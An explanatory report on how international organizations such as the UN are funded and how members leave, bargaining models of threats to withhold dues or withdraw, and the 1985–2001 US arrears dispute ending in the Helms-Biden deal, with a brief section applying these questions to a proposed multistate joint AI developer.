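# Withdrawal Threats and Unpaid Dues as Leverage over International Organizations, and What They Mean for a Joint AI Developer

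## How international organizations are paid for and how members leave

Political scientists usually define an international organization as a body with at least three member states, a founding treaty and its own secretariat. Researchers have catalogued 534 of them, from large global agencies to the International Grains Council, according to a 2026 article in Good Authority by Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas, who study why states leave such organizations. Most of these organizations cannot tax anyone and depend on what their members pay. A government that pays a large share can therefore try to change what an organization does by withholding its money or threatening to leave. How far it can go depends partly on the rules about dues and exit. This section starts with the rules of the United Nations (UN) because several other organizations copy its formula for dues.

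### Assessed and voluntary contributions

Assessed contributions are dues that members have a legal duty to pay under an agreed formula. Voluntary contributions are money that members choose to give, often for a purpose they name. According to *United Nations Issues* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress, states accept the duty to pay assessed contributions when they join. Those dues cover most of the UN's regular budget, its peacekeeping missions and the core work of its 15 specialized agencies. The agencies, which include the World Health Organization (WHO), are legally separate from the UN and have their own constitutions, members and budgets. The UN Children's Fund and the World Food Program rely on voluntary contributions, so a donor can stop giving next year without breaching a legal duty.

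The regular budget pays for the UN's central staff and its political, legal and human rights work. The General Assembly, in which all 193 members sit, approved $3.45 billion for 2026, about 7% less than the year before, according to the UN's announcement after the vote on December 30, 2025. Peacekeeping has a separate, larger budget of $5.4 billion for the year to June 2026. Its costs are divided among members on a different scale, which charges the five permanent members of the Security Council a larger share.

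### The scale of assessments

Every three years the Assembly adopts a scale of assessments, which sets each member's percentage share of the regular budget. The UN General Assembly's *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* (2024) covers 2025 to 2027. Shares are meant to reflect each member's capacity to pay. The calculation starts with a country's gross national income, averaged over three and six years to limit the effect of one unusual year, and then makes an allowance for debt. If a country's income per head is below the average for all members, its national income is also reduced by 80% of the percentage gap, so a country at half the average gets a 40% reduction. Every member must pay at least 0.001% of the budget, and none pays more than 22%. The maximum for the least developed countries is 0.01%.

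The United States pays exactly 22%, China 20% and Japan 6.9%, so three of the 193 members cover almost half the budget. On a budget of $3.45 billion, the US share is about $759 million and the lowest is $34,500. In 2025, 175 members each owed less than 1%, according to Pew Research Center's *How the United Nations is funded, and who pays the most* (2025). Because the shares must add up to 100%, the other members pay whatever the ceiling takes off the US bill.

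Here, a large contributor is a member whose share is too big for the others to replace quickly. If the United States stopped paying, the other 192 members would have to raise their payments by 28% to keep the regular budget whole. If Japan stopped, the increase would be a little over 7%, which would be unpleasant but manageable. Most members pay so little that the others would hardly notice if one of them stopped.

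Article 18 of the UN Charter gives each member one vote in the Assembly, however much it pays, and requires two-thirds of the members present and voting to decide budget questions. Members nearly always settle the budget by consensus. Some US policymakers complain of paying the most while having little influence over the budget, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues* (2025), an earlier briefing on US funding. The complaint has some basis, and it helps explain why a rich member might use its payments as leverage when it loses an argument. The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank instead weight votes, so the United States has far more say there.

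### The duty to pay and the loss of a vote

Under Article 17 of the Charter, reproduced in the United Nations' *About Finance and Budget*, the Assembly approves the budget and the members bear the expenses "as apportioned by the General Assembly". Because the Charter is a treaty, a member that has ratified it owes its share under international law, even if it did not vote for the budget or dislikes what the money pays for. The Assembly reaffirmed this in its 2024 resolution and urged members to pay in full, on time and "without imposing conditions".

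In January 2026, the United States announced that it was leaving many UN bodies. Reporters asked the UN spokesman, Stéphane Dujarric, whether the country still had to pay its full contribution. He answered that contributions to the regular and peacekeeping budgets are treaty obligations, according to the United Nations' *Daily Press Briefing by the Office of the Spokesperson for the Secretary-General* of January 8. On that view, a member that stays in the UN cannot reduce its bill by leaving particular UN bodies.

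Under Article 19 of the UN Charter, a member loses its vote in the General Assembly once its unpaid dues equal or exceed what it owed for the previous two full years. The Assembly can let the member keep voting if it failed to pay for reasons beyond its control. Pew Research Center reported that Afghanistan, Bolivia, São Tomé and Príncipe, and Venezuela had reached that limit in mid-2025, and that the Assembly had let São Tomé and Príncipe keep voting. Venezuela was $38 million behind and had no vote in January 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

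The rule works slowly against a large contributor. If dues stay level from year to year, a member that pays nothing reaches the limit after two years, but one that withholds a quarter of its dues takes eight years, and one that withholds a tenth takes twenty. At 2026 rates, the United States could owe about $1.5 billion before losing its vote, and then only in the Assembly. Article 19 does not affect votes in the Security Council, where the United States and the four other permanent members each hold a veto. The International Peace Institute's *Financing the United Nations Secretariat* (2020) describes the incentives to pay quickly as weak, which seems fair.

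### Paying late, withholding, threatening and leaving

A government can put financial pressure on an organization by paying late, withholding part of its dues, threatening to leave, or leaving. These actions differ in legal status as well as severity.

UN financial rules give members thirty days to pay after the Secretary-General sends an assessment letter at the start of the year. Paying later breaks the rules, but most members do it. According to the Pew Research Center, no more than 53 of the 193 members have met the deadline in any year since 2019. The reasons are often ordinary. The US fiscal year begins in October, nine months after the UN's, and some governments are short of cash. Late payment becomes a form of pressure when a government delays on purpose, but outsiders often cannot tell whether it has.

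A member withholds when it deliberately refuses to pay some or all of its assessed contributions while remaining in the organization. This breaks the duty to pay in Article 17. For example, a 1994 US law caps the country's share of UN peacekeeping costs at 25%, but the UN now bills it for 26.15%. The UN does not accept the lower figure, so the unpaid difference accumulates as debt.

Arrears are assessed contributions that are due and unpaid for any reason, including late payment and withholding. (In UN accounts, the word applies only from January 1 of the following year.) A large arrears figure is therefore poor evidence of an attempt at leverage unless it is clear how much of it comes from political decisions and how much from the timing of payments.

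A member that threatens to leave does not breach its duty to pay as long as it keeps paying. The threat may be a minister's remark, a bill in a national parliament, or a withdrawal notice, which is a formal statement that the member will leave and usually takes effect after a waiting period. *Terminating Treaties* (Helfer, 2012) explains that the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement that governs how treaties work, lets a state revoke its notice at any time before it takes effect. A member can therefore use a notice to threaten withdrawal by a set date without committing itself to leave.

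A state may lawfully leave an organization if it follows the withdrawal procedure. If it ignores the procedure, it remains a party and may be in breach if it stops meeting its obligations. A member that withholds a tenth of its dues is in breach, but it could lawfully take the more drastic step of leaving if it gave proper notice and paid its dues until its withdrawal took effect.

### Withdrawal clauses

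Many founding treaties contain a withdrawal clause, an article on how a member may leave. In *Insuring the weak*, Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans examined 264 organizations founded between 1944 and 2014 and found a clause in 146 of the original treaties.
41% of organizations that decide by unanimity had one, compared with 57% of those that decide by majority and 77% of those that weight votes. Daßler and colleagues argue that states without a veto want a way out before they agree to join. The figures fit that explanation, but they are a correlation, and the paper does not present them as proof of cause.

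International organizations have differed from the start in how much notice a departing member must give. *Termination of Membership in the United Nations* (1960), an article in the *University of Malaya Law Review*, collects the early withdrawal provisions. The League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, required two years' notice. The Food and Agriculture Organization and the International Civil Aviation Organization required one year, and members could not give notice during an initial period. A member of the International Monetary Fund or the World Bank could leave on the day its written notice arrived. Helfer finds that treaties of all kinds now usually require twelve or six months' notice, and that most withdrawal clauses do not require the departing state to give a reason.

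During the waiting period the member keeps all its obligations, including its dues. It still owes any earlier debts after it leaves, because under the Vienna Convention withdrawal doesn't cancel obligations that arose before it. Some founders went further and made payment a condition of exit. Under the Food and Agriculture Organization's clause, a withdrawal took effect only if the member had paid for every year of membership, including the financial year after its notice. Without such a condition, a state can leave without first paying what it owes.

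The waiting period also gives the remaining members time to find other funding or negotiate. Daßler and colleagues point out that the departing state can use the same months to seek better terms.

The UN Charter has articles on admission, suspension and expulsion, but its drafters deliberately included none on leaving. At the founding conference in San Francisco in 1945, delegates dropped a Uruguayan proposal to forbid withdrawal. Some doubted that their countries would ratify a permanent commitment. Others objected that a majority could amend the Charter and bind members that had voted against the change. The delegates also left out an explicit right to leave. The rapporteur explained that this omission was not intended to impair a right that every state already had as a sovereign equal.

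The record is more mixed than that explanation suggests. *Withdrawal from the United Nations: The Indonesian Intermezzo* (Schwelb, 1967) cites a subcommittee at the same conference that unanimously opposed a right to withdraw, and adds that neither Britain, the United States nor the Soviet Union was fully consistent on the question.

Indonesia announced in January 1965 that it was leaving the UN in protest at Malaysia's seat on the Security Council, and it came back in September 1966. On Schwelb's reading, the UN considered Indonesia's membership to have continued, and the Assembly then had to settle what Indonesia owed for the two years. Several communist states had left UN agencies in the 1950s and later returned on similar terms. Helfer writes that they accepted that they had only paused their participation, and paid part of the dues that had built up in their absence.

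When a treaty has no exit clause, the Vienna Convention lets a state withdraw only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and the state must give twelve months' notice. Lawyers disagreed from the beginning about which treaties qualify. Humphrey Waldock, who drafted an early version of the rule, counted the founding treaties of international organizations among those a state may leave. Practice has supported his view. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas know of no organization that has refused to let a member withdraw, even where its treaty had no exit clause. A missing clause, as in WHO's constitution, still leaves room for argument about notice and money.

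### The same question for a joint AI developer

A joint AI developer is a proposed organization, owned and funded by several states, that would build advanced AI for its members. Its founders would have to decide whether members owe fixed dues, whether larger contributors get more votes, and on what terms a member may leave. If a few governments paid most of the bill, any one of them could withhold a payment or give notice of withdrawal to try to change what the developer builds or who may use it. With five equal funders, for example, if one left, the other four would each pay 25% more, close to the 28% increase that UN members would face without the United States. A large contributor might also be able to keep building AI alone, in which case it would lose less by leaving and the others would have more reason to take its threat seriously.

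## What bargaining theory says about threats to stop paying or leave

A member that dislikes what an organization does can complain or leave. The economist Albert Hirschman built his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* on that choice. His *Exit, Voice, and the State* describes voice as complaining while remaining a member, "in the hope of improving matters", and exit as taking one's business elsewhere. Withholding dues falls between the two, because the member keeps its seat and goes on arguing but takes away some of its money, as a departing member would.

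For states, voice covers most of ordinary diplomacy, including debates, votes and backroom deals. In *Exit from International Organizations* (2025), von Borzyskowski and Vabulas write that states often turn to exit when these methods fail. They describe exit as brinkmanship, meant to show the other members that losing a member could hurt them more than changing the organization. Whether the others give way depends on how much each side would lose.

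### The size of a concession

A simple bargaining model has two sides, a large contributor and the other members acting as a group. Membership on the present terms is worth u to the contributor after it pays its dues, and leaving is worth o, its outside option. The other members get V if the contributor stays and W if it leaves. The contributor demands a change that is worth t to it and reduces the others' value by t.

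If the others agree, the contributor gets u + t, which is u + t − o more than it would get by leaving. The remaining members get V − t, which is V − t − W more than they would have without it. In a simple case like this one, the solution that the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 gives both sides the same gain over having no deal. Setting the two gains equal gives:

t = ½[(V − W) − (u − o)]

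Here V − W is what the remaining members lose if the contributor leaves, and u − o is what the contributor loses. The concession is half the difference, so the contributor wins one only if its departure would hurt the others more than itself.

Suppose V is 100, W is 70, u is 20 and o is 10. If the contributor left, the remaining members would lose 30 and the contributor would lose 10, so t is 10. If a reserve fund or new payers raised W to 90, each side would lose 10 from a departure and t would fall to 0. If W were any higher, the contributor would have to offer something to keep its place. Nobody can measure these quantities for a real organization, but the example shows that the remaining members can weaken a threat by becoming less dependent on the contributor's money.

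The contributor can also improve its position by finding a better alternative. If another organization offers it 20, the concession it receives rises from 10 to 15. States know that their alternatives affect their bargaining power, which can make them wary of cooperating closely. *How uncertainty about outside options impedes international cooperation* (Urpelainen, 2012) models states that fear the policy changes required by an agreement will leave them with worse alternatives later. In the model, uncertainty about that effect impedes deep cooperation.

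### When a threat to leave is empty

Oddly, the even split gives the contributor a concession for a threat that it would harm itself by carrying out. In the example, the contributor gets 20 by staying and only 10 by leaving. In the 1980s the economists Ken Binmore, Avner Shaked and John Sutton argued that a party's outside option, such as leaving, should change a deal only if it is worth more to that party than what the party could get anyway. Economists call this the outside option principle.

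Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, uses a house sale to show when an outside offer helps a seller. The owner would accept £50,000 and the buyer would pay up to £70,000. If they are equally patient, they will probably settle on £60,000. A fixed offer of £59,000 from someone else does not help the owner, because the buyer knows the owner would rather have £60,000. If the other offer is £65,000, the buyer has to match it, or at most beat it by a penny.

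The two approaches lead to quite different results for the contributor. The table uses the same values as before (V = 100, W = 70, u = 20) and assumes the present terms continue if the threat fails.

| Value of leaving (o) | Concession under an even split | Concession under the outside option principle |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 20 | 15 | 0 |
| 30 | 20 | 10 |

Which column fits better depends on how membership might end. The outside option principle assumes that the contributor leaves only if it chooses to. Muthoo also considers talks that could collapse for reasons neither side controls. Because each day of haggling then carries some risk of collapse, what each side would get afterward affects the deal, even if neither would choose that outcome. The even split is a better guide in such cases. For example, an election or a hostile parliament could end a country's membership while its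 diplomats are still looking for a compromise. A government that is plainly free to stay should therefore get less from a threat to leave than one whose parliament might force it out.

The outside option principle is also less reliable when the alternative partner can bargain too. In *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, Abreu and Manea study a seller facing two possible buyers. If the buyers value the item at 100 and 40, and everyone is very patient, the principle predicts a price of 50. They find other equilibria, or stable combinations of strategies, in which the price ranges from 50 to 100 and the parties may delay agreement. A contributor with two organizations competing for its money might also get more than the principle predicts.

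### Why withholding can be a stronger lever than leaving

An inside option is what a party gets while a dispute drags on. Muthoo's example is a married couple. If neither spouse would do well after a divorce, threatening to divorce achieves nothing, and the spouse who suffers less from the quarrelling gets the better terms. A state that withholds its dues can be like the spouse who suffers less. It keeps its money, its seat and, for at least two years under Article 19, its vote in the UN General Assembly, while the organization may have to freeze hiring or cut programs.

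The concession formula works here if the payoffs during the dispute replace the payoffs after a departure. Suppose the contributor gets 22 while it withholds, because the money it saves slightly outweighs the ill will, and the remaining members get 88. Returning to the old terms would leave the others 12 better off and the contributor 2 worse off. If both sides are equally patient, the concession is half the sum of those two amounts, or 7. A threat to leave for an outside option of 10 would have won nothing under the outside option principle. Withholding works better because the contributor can keep doing it without hurting itself.

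A party also bargains better if it can hold out longer. Muthoo gives the examples of a union with a large strike fund and a firm with a full warehouse. Margaret Thatcher's government had Britain's Coal Board build up a year's worth of coal before taking on the miners' union. A reserve fund helps an international organization in the same way. If the fund keeps the remaining members at 98 during the dispute, the concession falls from 7 to 2.

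The leverage does not fall to zero, because the contributor still gains by not paying. Removing that gain would take a penalty, such as interest on late dues or a quicker loss of votes. If the penalty lowered the contributor's payoff during the dispute from 22 to 18, each side would lose 2 from the standoff and the leverage would disappear. This suggests that a reserve and a penalty for late payment work better together than either alone.

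Unpaid dues accumulate as debt, so a member that expects to pay eventually is only delaying the payment. If the other members also expect it to pay, and can borrow or draw on reserves in the meantime, they have less reason to give in.

### What makes a threat believable

A state that leaves an international organization loses more than the organization's services. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that political risk firms are more likely to downgrade a country after it exits, and that other countries are less likely to sign treaties with it. A country that exits is also less likely to win a temporary seat on the UN Security Council. These losses make a state's outside option worse and its threat to leave less believable. They vary by state. The United States, for example, has a permanent Council seat and doesn't need to be elected to one.

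A government can make its threat more credible by making it harder for itself to back down. Muthoo quotes the economist Thomas Schelling on union leaders who stir up their members before wage talks. The leaders can then tell management that they would lose their jobs if they accepted less than they demanded. The tactic works only if backing down would harm the leaders enough to deter them.

A law can do the same for a government. The US cap on peacekeeping payments, for example, lets American diplomats say that they have no authority to agree to more. But if the other members have made an equally firm promise not to accept the demand, neither side can compromise. A strict law may also forbid the government to pay even if the organization offers most of what it wanted. Such a law gives the government leverage only when the other members can meet its conditions.

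Domestic audiences matter for similar reasons. In Muthoo's account, a government that has made a public promise to voters can hold out longer than one that answers to no electorate. But if many voters value the organization, or domestic companies profit from its contracts, the other members can reasonably suspect that the government will stay.

Threats also lose force when a government repeats them and never acts. Each time it stays on the old terms, the others learn that it values membership more than it claimed. Before that, they may be unable to tell whether it would really leave. Lipscy's *Renegotiating the World Order* describes how Brazil and Spain both announced in 1926 that they would leave the League of Nations, which planned to give Germany a permanent seat on its Council but not them. The permanent members refused their demands and offered "semi-permanent" seats, which both countries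 rejected. Spain later changed its mind and stayed, while Brazil left for good, so the permanent members learned which threat was serious only by refusing both.

### Why the remaining members may refuse

In the original example, the remaining members should pay 10 to avoid losing 30, as long as no other contributor follows with the same demand. If three more members of similar weight did, the concessions would total 40, which is more than the 30 lost by letting the first member go. Refusing can therefore make sense even when it costs more than the first concession, if it discourages later threats.

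Refusing a demand deters only members that were bluffing or undecided, because a state that would do better elsewhere will leave anyway. Refusing is more useful when other members could plausibly make the same demand. If only one contributor is large enough to cause a crisis, conceding sets a less dangerous precedent, although that contributor could still demand more later.

A concession is worth making only if the contributor then pays, but a government that has just won something by withholding has learned that withholding works and may make a second demand. The remaining members may therefore prefer to exchange the reform for the money in stages, or to ask for the money first. For its threat to work, a government must also credibly promise to stop withholding once its demand is met, and it may be unable to do so if it has limited its own freedom to back down or faces an election.

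The model also assumes that the remaining members act as one party, but each would like the others to cover the missing money. A small member that cares little about the disputed policy may prefer giving in to paying higher dues, while a richer one may be willing to pay to protect it. If they cannot agree on who pays, W stays low, and the contributor has more leverage than the group's combined wealth would suggest.

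### Outside options and the power of leading states

Political scientists have used outside options to explain why some states get their way more often than their votes would suggest. Erik Voeten's 2001 article on the UN Security Council considers a leading state that could use force alone or with allies if the Council refused to authorize it. The other permanent members could veto authorization, but that would not stop the operation. They may therefore approve something close to what the leading state wants to keep some influence over what that state does.

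Randall Stone's *Controlling Institutions* (2011) focuses more on influence exercised outside formal votes. He argues that leading states accept formal rules that give weaker members a larger voice. In return, weaker members tolerate informal interference when a leading state has urgent interests, because it has attractive alternatives and they want to keep it involved. On this account, a leading state should seldom need to make open threats. A public threat would suggest that its informal influence had failed, which fits von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's view that states turn to exit when voice fails.

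Lipscy puts more weight on an organization's field. Many kinds of donor can give development aid, so a dissatisfied member of an aid organization can put its money elsewhere. But managing a financial crisis takes worldwide surveillance, large sums at short notice, and political cover for imposing unpopular conditions, so a state that disliked the International Monetary Fund (IMF) would struggle to find or build a substitute.

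In the early 1980s Japan demanded more votes, more Japanese staff and more recognition for its ideas about development at both the IMF and the World Bank, and it threatened to withhold contributions. Lipscy finds that Japan got what it wanted much faster at the World Bank, where members had better alternatives. Other differences between the two institutions could explain part of the gap, but this is better evidence than a comparison of unrelated disputes because the country, the period and the tactic were the same.

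Lipscy's argument and the concession formula can imply different results. Competition between organizations gives the contributor better alternatives, which raises o. But if other donors or institutions can also replace what the contributor provided, W rises too, and the concession may not grow. A contributor has the most leverage when it has good alternatives and the remaining members cannot replace its contribution.

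### Exit clauses as insurance

So far the threats have come from states with money, but a right to leave can also protect states that expect to lose votes. In their study of withdrawal clauses, Daßler and colleagues model a member that joins for a known benefit, after which a majority can change the policy at its expense. Suppose the benefit is 20, and leaving without a legal right to do so would mean a loss of 15 from disruption and damaged reputation. The majority can then impose losses of up to 35 before the member leaves, which would make the member 15 worse off than if it had never joined. A free right to exit limits the losses the majority can impose to 20, and a veto lets the member keep the whole benefit.

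This would explain why exit clauses are more common where members can be outvoted. Controlling for size, subject and the founders' relative power, Daßler and colleagues estimate that the chance of an exit clause is almost 70% where decisions don't require unanimity and about 40% where they do.

In 1944, when governments were designing the IMF, an adviser to the US State Department wrote that small nations' ability to withdraw "acts as a brake" on the larger voting powers, according to *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations*, by Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans. In bargaining theory, however, a "weak" state is one that others can outvote, even if it is rich, so the United States is weak in the UN General Assembly. Daßler and colleagues argue that declining powers now use exit clauses, which founders had included to reassure weaker states, to extort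 concessions or sabotage organizations. They suggest special penalties for powerful members that leave.

Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Kruck (2024), in *How Negative Institutional Power Moderates Contestation*, compared twelve cases and found that a dissatisfied power's ability to block an institution's decisions influences how it challenges that institution. Giving a large contributor a veto might therefore reduce its reasons to leave, but it would also let the contributor obstruct the organization from inside.

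### Predictions for the cases

Case histories can test the direction of these effects but not the formula's exact numbers. They also have a built-in bias. If both sides know each other's alternatives, the majority will avoid provoking an exit and nobody will need to make a threat. The disputes that become public may therefore be the ones in which somebody misjudged the other side, and quiet successes will be missing from the record. With that caution, the theory gives six predictions:

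- Contributors should win more when the remaining members cannot replace their money, and less once reserves or new payers appear.
- Withholding should win more than threatening to leave, unless the contributor has a better alternative or might leave against its government's wishes.
- Threats to leave should work better where other organizations, or the state acting alone, can do the same job.
- Governments that cannot easily back down should win larger concessions when the others can meet their terms, and get stuck in longer disputes when they cannot.
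- Repeated threats should win less each time if the government does not carry them out.
- The remaining members should resist more when other contributors could copy the demand, or when they doubt that a concession will bring the money back.

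## US arrears and the cut in its UN dues, 1985–2001

Between 1985 and 2001 the United States withheld part of its UN dues, ran up the largest debt of any member, and then got a cut in its dues in return for paying most of what it owed. Withholding won a concession more clearly here than in any other major dispute over UN money. The UN's weakness against large debtors had already become clear in the 1960s, when the United States was demanding that the Soviet Union and France pay their debts.

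### The crisis of 1964–65

In 1956, after Israel, Britain and France attacked Egypt, the General Assembly sent 6,000 troops to stand between the two sides. In 1960 the Security Council authorized a larger force for the Congo, which soon averaged 20,000 troops. The Assembly charged members for both forces through special accounts outside the regular budget. The Soviet Union refused to pay for either force, and France refused to pay for the one in the Congo. By the fall of 1961 the UN was nearly $100 million short, a large gap for an organization whose regular budget was still only $118 million in 1967.

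In *United Nations Financing*, a study for the US Congress, Magnusson (1967) describes the legal dispute over peacekeeping costs. The Soviet government held that only the Security Council could authorize peacekeeping or decide how to pay for it. France held that the charges for the Congo operation were not binding. The General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether the costs were "expenses of the organization", which members must pay under Article 17 of the UN Charter. In July 1962 the court advised, by nine votes to five, that they were. Several states then paid what they had denied owing. The Soviet Union and France still did not pay, and pointed out that an advisory opinion was not binding.

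If these debts counted as arrears, Article 19 required the Assembly to take away the debtors' votes. The Soviet Union and six other states had passed the two-year limit when the Assembly met in December 1964, and France and eight others joined them on January 1. To avoid testing whether they could still vote, the Assembly stopped voting and did only what no member objected to. Albania nearly ended this arrangement in February by demanding a roll call. The US ambassador, Adlai Stevenson, let the vote go ahead by calling it procedural.

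Washington had insisted that the rule applied, but was losing support. The secretary of state warned in mid-1965, in *Memorandum From Secretary of State Rusk to President Johnson*, that most members would no longer back enforcement. Canada had already said it could not. Rusk recommended giving way, keeping the debts on the books, and claiming the same freedom for the United States, which would then "not feel bound to pay" for major UN activities it opposed. He thought this would make the retreat easier for Congress to accept. Stevenson's successor, Arthur Goldberg, announced the new position in August.

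According to the United Nations record of the settlement, members agreed not to raise Article 19 over the two forces and to cover the shortfall with voluntary contributions. By September, Britain, Canada, the Scandinavian countries and others had given or pledged $20 million. The Soviet Union and France had given nothing, and in early 1967 the Soviet debt was $76 million.

The Soviet Union had therefore kept both its money and its vote. The United States had done something similar on a small scale in 1954, when Congress barred the use of American money to compensate US staff whom the UN had dismissed as suspected communists, even though the World Court had found that the UN was obliged to pay them.

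### Congress starts to withhold

By the early 1980s the United States was regularly refusing to pay for particular items in the UN's regular budget. In 1985 Congress made a broader demand that members weight votes on budget questions in proportion to contributions, which Article 18 of the UN Charter does not allow. Unless they did, an amendment named after Senator Nancy Kassebaum and Representative Gerald Solomon would limit US payments to 20% of the UN budget, below the assessed share of 25%.

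The Assembly kept one vote per member, but in December 1986 it agreed to have a committee settle the outline of the budget by consensus, which gave the United States a way to block spending it disliked. Richard Holbrooke, the US ambassador who negotiated lower dues in 2000, told senators that the Reagan administration had put consensus in place to protect American interests, according to testimony in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *A Report on the United Nations Reforms* (2001). Holbrooke needed consensus himself to get the lower dues, so Cuba, Iraq or Libya could have blocked the deal by objecting.

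The next dispute was over peacekeeping. UN peacekeeping costs rose from $384 million in 1988 to more than $4 billion in 1994, according to Brett Schaefer's *Time for a New Helms–Biden Agreement to Reform the U.N.* (2022), and the UN was charging the United States over 30% of the total. Schaefer works at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and favors using dues as leverage. President Clinton asked the Assembly for a lower rate in 1993. When the other members refused, Congress passed the 25% cap in 1994, and Clinton signed it. After the cap took effect in October 1995, every new mission added to the debt, including those the United States had voted for in the Security Council.

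### What the United States owed in 1999

GAO's *Status of U.S. Contributions and Arrears* (1999) is the best account of the debt. (GAO, then called the General Accounting Office, audits the government for Congress.) On January 1, 1999, the United States owed the UN $1.294 billion, which was 64% of all members' debts for the regular budget, peacekeeping and the war crimes tribunals. About three-quarters of the US debt was for peacekeeping.

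The government had decided never to pay $472 million of this, for legal and policy reasons. The largest item was $163 million charged above the 25% cap. Another $123 million came from an earlier dispute over a higher peacekeeping rate, which the Assembly had set to cover shortfalls after the Soviet Union broke up. The United States had also withheld $100 million from a fund that repays UN staff for the income tax they owe at home, because it considered the repayments to Americans excessive. It refused to pay smaller amounts for a conference center in Addis Ababa, built during a famine, and for aid to the Palestine Liberation Organization.

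The United States did not dispute the remaining $822 million, and this money gave Congress most of its leverage. Congress could offer to pay it in return for reforms, whereas offering to pay the disputed $472 million would have meant abandoning the principles behind each refusal. Congress had already set aside $575 million for arrears in its 1998 and 1999 budgets and made the payment depend on a further law.

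The UN's creditors were mostly its own members. Because some members had not paid, it owed 73 governments $1.1 billion for troops, equipment and other help with peacekeeping, including $157 million to France, $51 million to India, $38 million to Pakistan and $143 million to the United States itself. Governments that had sent soldiers were in effect lending the UN the money that others withheld. This made the withholding easier to sustain and gave many members a direct interest in a settlement.

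### The Article 19 calculation

By 1999 the United States was close to losing its Assembly vote. The UN applies the two-year limit to a member's arrears on January 1. GAO projected that US arrears would be $1,435 million on January 1, 2000. It added $669 million in dues for 1999 to the $1,294 million already owed, then subtracted $508 million in payments that the State Department planned to make during the year and $20 million in credits for unspent peacekeeping money.

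US dues were $613 million for 1998 and $669 million for 1999, a total of $1,282 million. To keep its vote, the United States therefore had to pay about $153 million more than it had planned.

| January 1 | Two years' dues ($ million) | Arrears ($ million) | Margin ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 2,643 | 1,231 | 1,412 |
| 1997 | 2,098 | 1,303 | 795 |
| 1998 | 1,480 | 1,313 | 167 |
| 1999 | 1,320 | 1,294 | 26 |
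| 2000 (estimate) | 1,282 | 1,435 | −153 |

The debt had barely grown in the first four years. The margin disappeared because the amount a member could owe without penalty fell along with its dues. The UN closed or shrank several missions, and the annual US peacekeeping bill fell from about $1 billion in 1995 to an estimated $320 million in 1999.

### The Helms-Biden law

In November 1999 Congress and the White House agreed on terms for paying US arrears to the UN. The law is named after Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and a longtime critic of the UN, and Joseph Biden, the committee's senior Democrat. It offered $926 million in three payments.

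| Payment | Amount | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| First | $100 million | No UN taxes on Americans, no standing UN army, no interest on US arrears, no outside borrowing |
| Second | $582 million | No member to pay more than 22% of the regular budget or 25% of peacekeeping |
| Third | $244 million | Stronger auditing, staff evaluation and budget control at the UN and three of its agencies |

The second payment included $107 million that the UN owed the United States and Congress was willing to write off, so the cash came to $819 million. The three agencies were WHO, the Food and Agriculture Organization and the International Labour Organization. Congress also wanted the UN to move the disputed arrears into a separate account and restore the seat on its budget advisory committee that the United States had lost in 1996.

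The conditions Congress set on the first payment mostly barred the UN from doing things it was not doing anyway, but two of them mattered for leverage. They ruled out charging interest on US arrears and borrowing from outside sources, the two defenses against withholding that the bargaining model recommends. If the UN accepted those terms, it would be just as exposed to withholding the next time.

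The deal also depended on a domestic dispute over American funding for groups that promote abortion rights abroad. Other UN members could not influence this dispute, which had held up the money, and Clinton had to accept new restrictions on those groups. Holbrooke was asking members to accept $926 million as full payment of a debt that the UN put at $1.52 billion. Global Policy Forum's *Chronology of the UN Financial Situation* records that diplomats in New York showed little enthusiasm for giving the richest country a $600 million discount.

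### Holbrooke's negotiation

Holbrooke had promised the Senate that UN reform would be his "highest sustained priority". He held more than 300 meetings with individual ambassadors, and his team held over 500 more. Washington sent about 800 cables telling its embassies to press governments directly. His staff kept a daily log of where each of the 189 members stood, who made its decisions and what might change its position. Several ambassadors from small countries told him that no American ambassador to the UN had called on them before.

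The peacekeeping demand was much the larger of the two. Lowering the ceiling on any member's share of the regular budget from 25% to 22% would cost the other members about $34 million a year between them. Cutting the American share of peacekeeping to 25%, from the 31.4% projected for 2001, would cost them nearly $200 million in a year when missions cost $3 billion. Most members had received discounts of 80% or 90% on peacekeeping since 1973, when the Assembly devised the scale for a single mission in the Sinai. Holbrooke testified that meeting the target at once would have raised the bills of dozens of countries by close to 1,000%.

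The Assembly agreed in full to the cut Congress wanted in the US share of the regular budget. The agreement nearly failed because many governments had already passed their budgets for 2001. Ted Turner, the founder of CNN, offered a one-time gift of $34 million to cover the first year's shortfall. On peacekeeping, members agreed to a new scale that would lower the American rate to about 27.6% by July 2001, roughly 60% of the reduction Congress wanted, with further cuts to follow. The Assembly adopted both scales on December 23, 2000, after two days in which delegates slept on the committee room floor.

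### Who paid the difference

When the ceiling last fell, in the early 1970s, newly admitted members made up the money, but in 2000 existing members had to pay more. South Korea took the largest increase in dollars. China's share of the regular budget rose by 54% and its peacekeeping share by more than 60%. Under the old method, Russia's share of the regular budget would have fallen from 1.08% to 0.64% because its economy had shrunk, but Russia accepted 1.2%. Holbrooke said the deal would have been impossible without Russia's agreement.

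On peacekeeping, 29 countries agreed to increases of 50% to 500%. Israel, Hungary, Estonia, Slovenia, South Korea, Cyprus and Malta gave up their discounts entirely, some of them over several years. Negotiators protected the poorest states from increases.

Some of this would have happened without American pressure. China and South Korea had grown quickly, and their dues would eventually have risen under a scale based on capacity to pay. The deal sped this up by using more recent income figures. The Americans wanted a three-year average in place of the existing six-year one, and the compromise averaged the two, a method still in use. Holbrooke said that the fight over this detail almost brought down the agreement.

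Japan, the second-largest contributor, had not run up a comparable debt, but its bill also fell, for the first time since it joined the UN.

### The Senate releases the money

The law did not yet allow the second payment because the peacekeeping rate was above 25%. On February 7, 2001, the Senate voted 99–0 to change "25 percent" to "28.15 percent" in the condition. The Congressional Record (2001), the official transcript of debates, quotes Helms as saying that the law had worked and that the Senate should reward the UN's progress. The House of Representatives did not pass the change until late September, after the terrorist attacks on New York and Washington. The other UN members had therefore made their concession nine months before Congress finished approving what it had offered in return.

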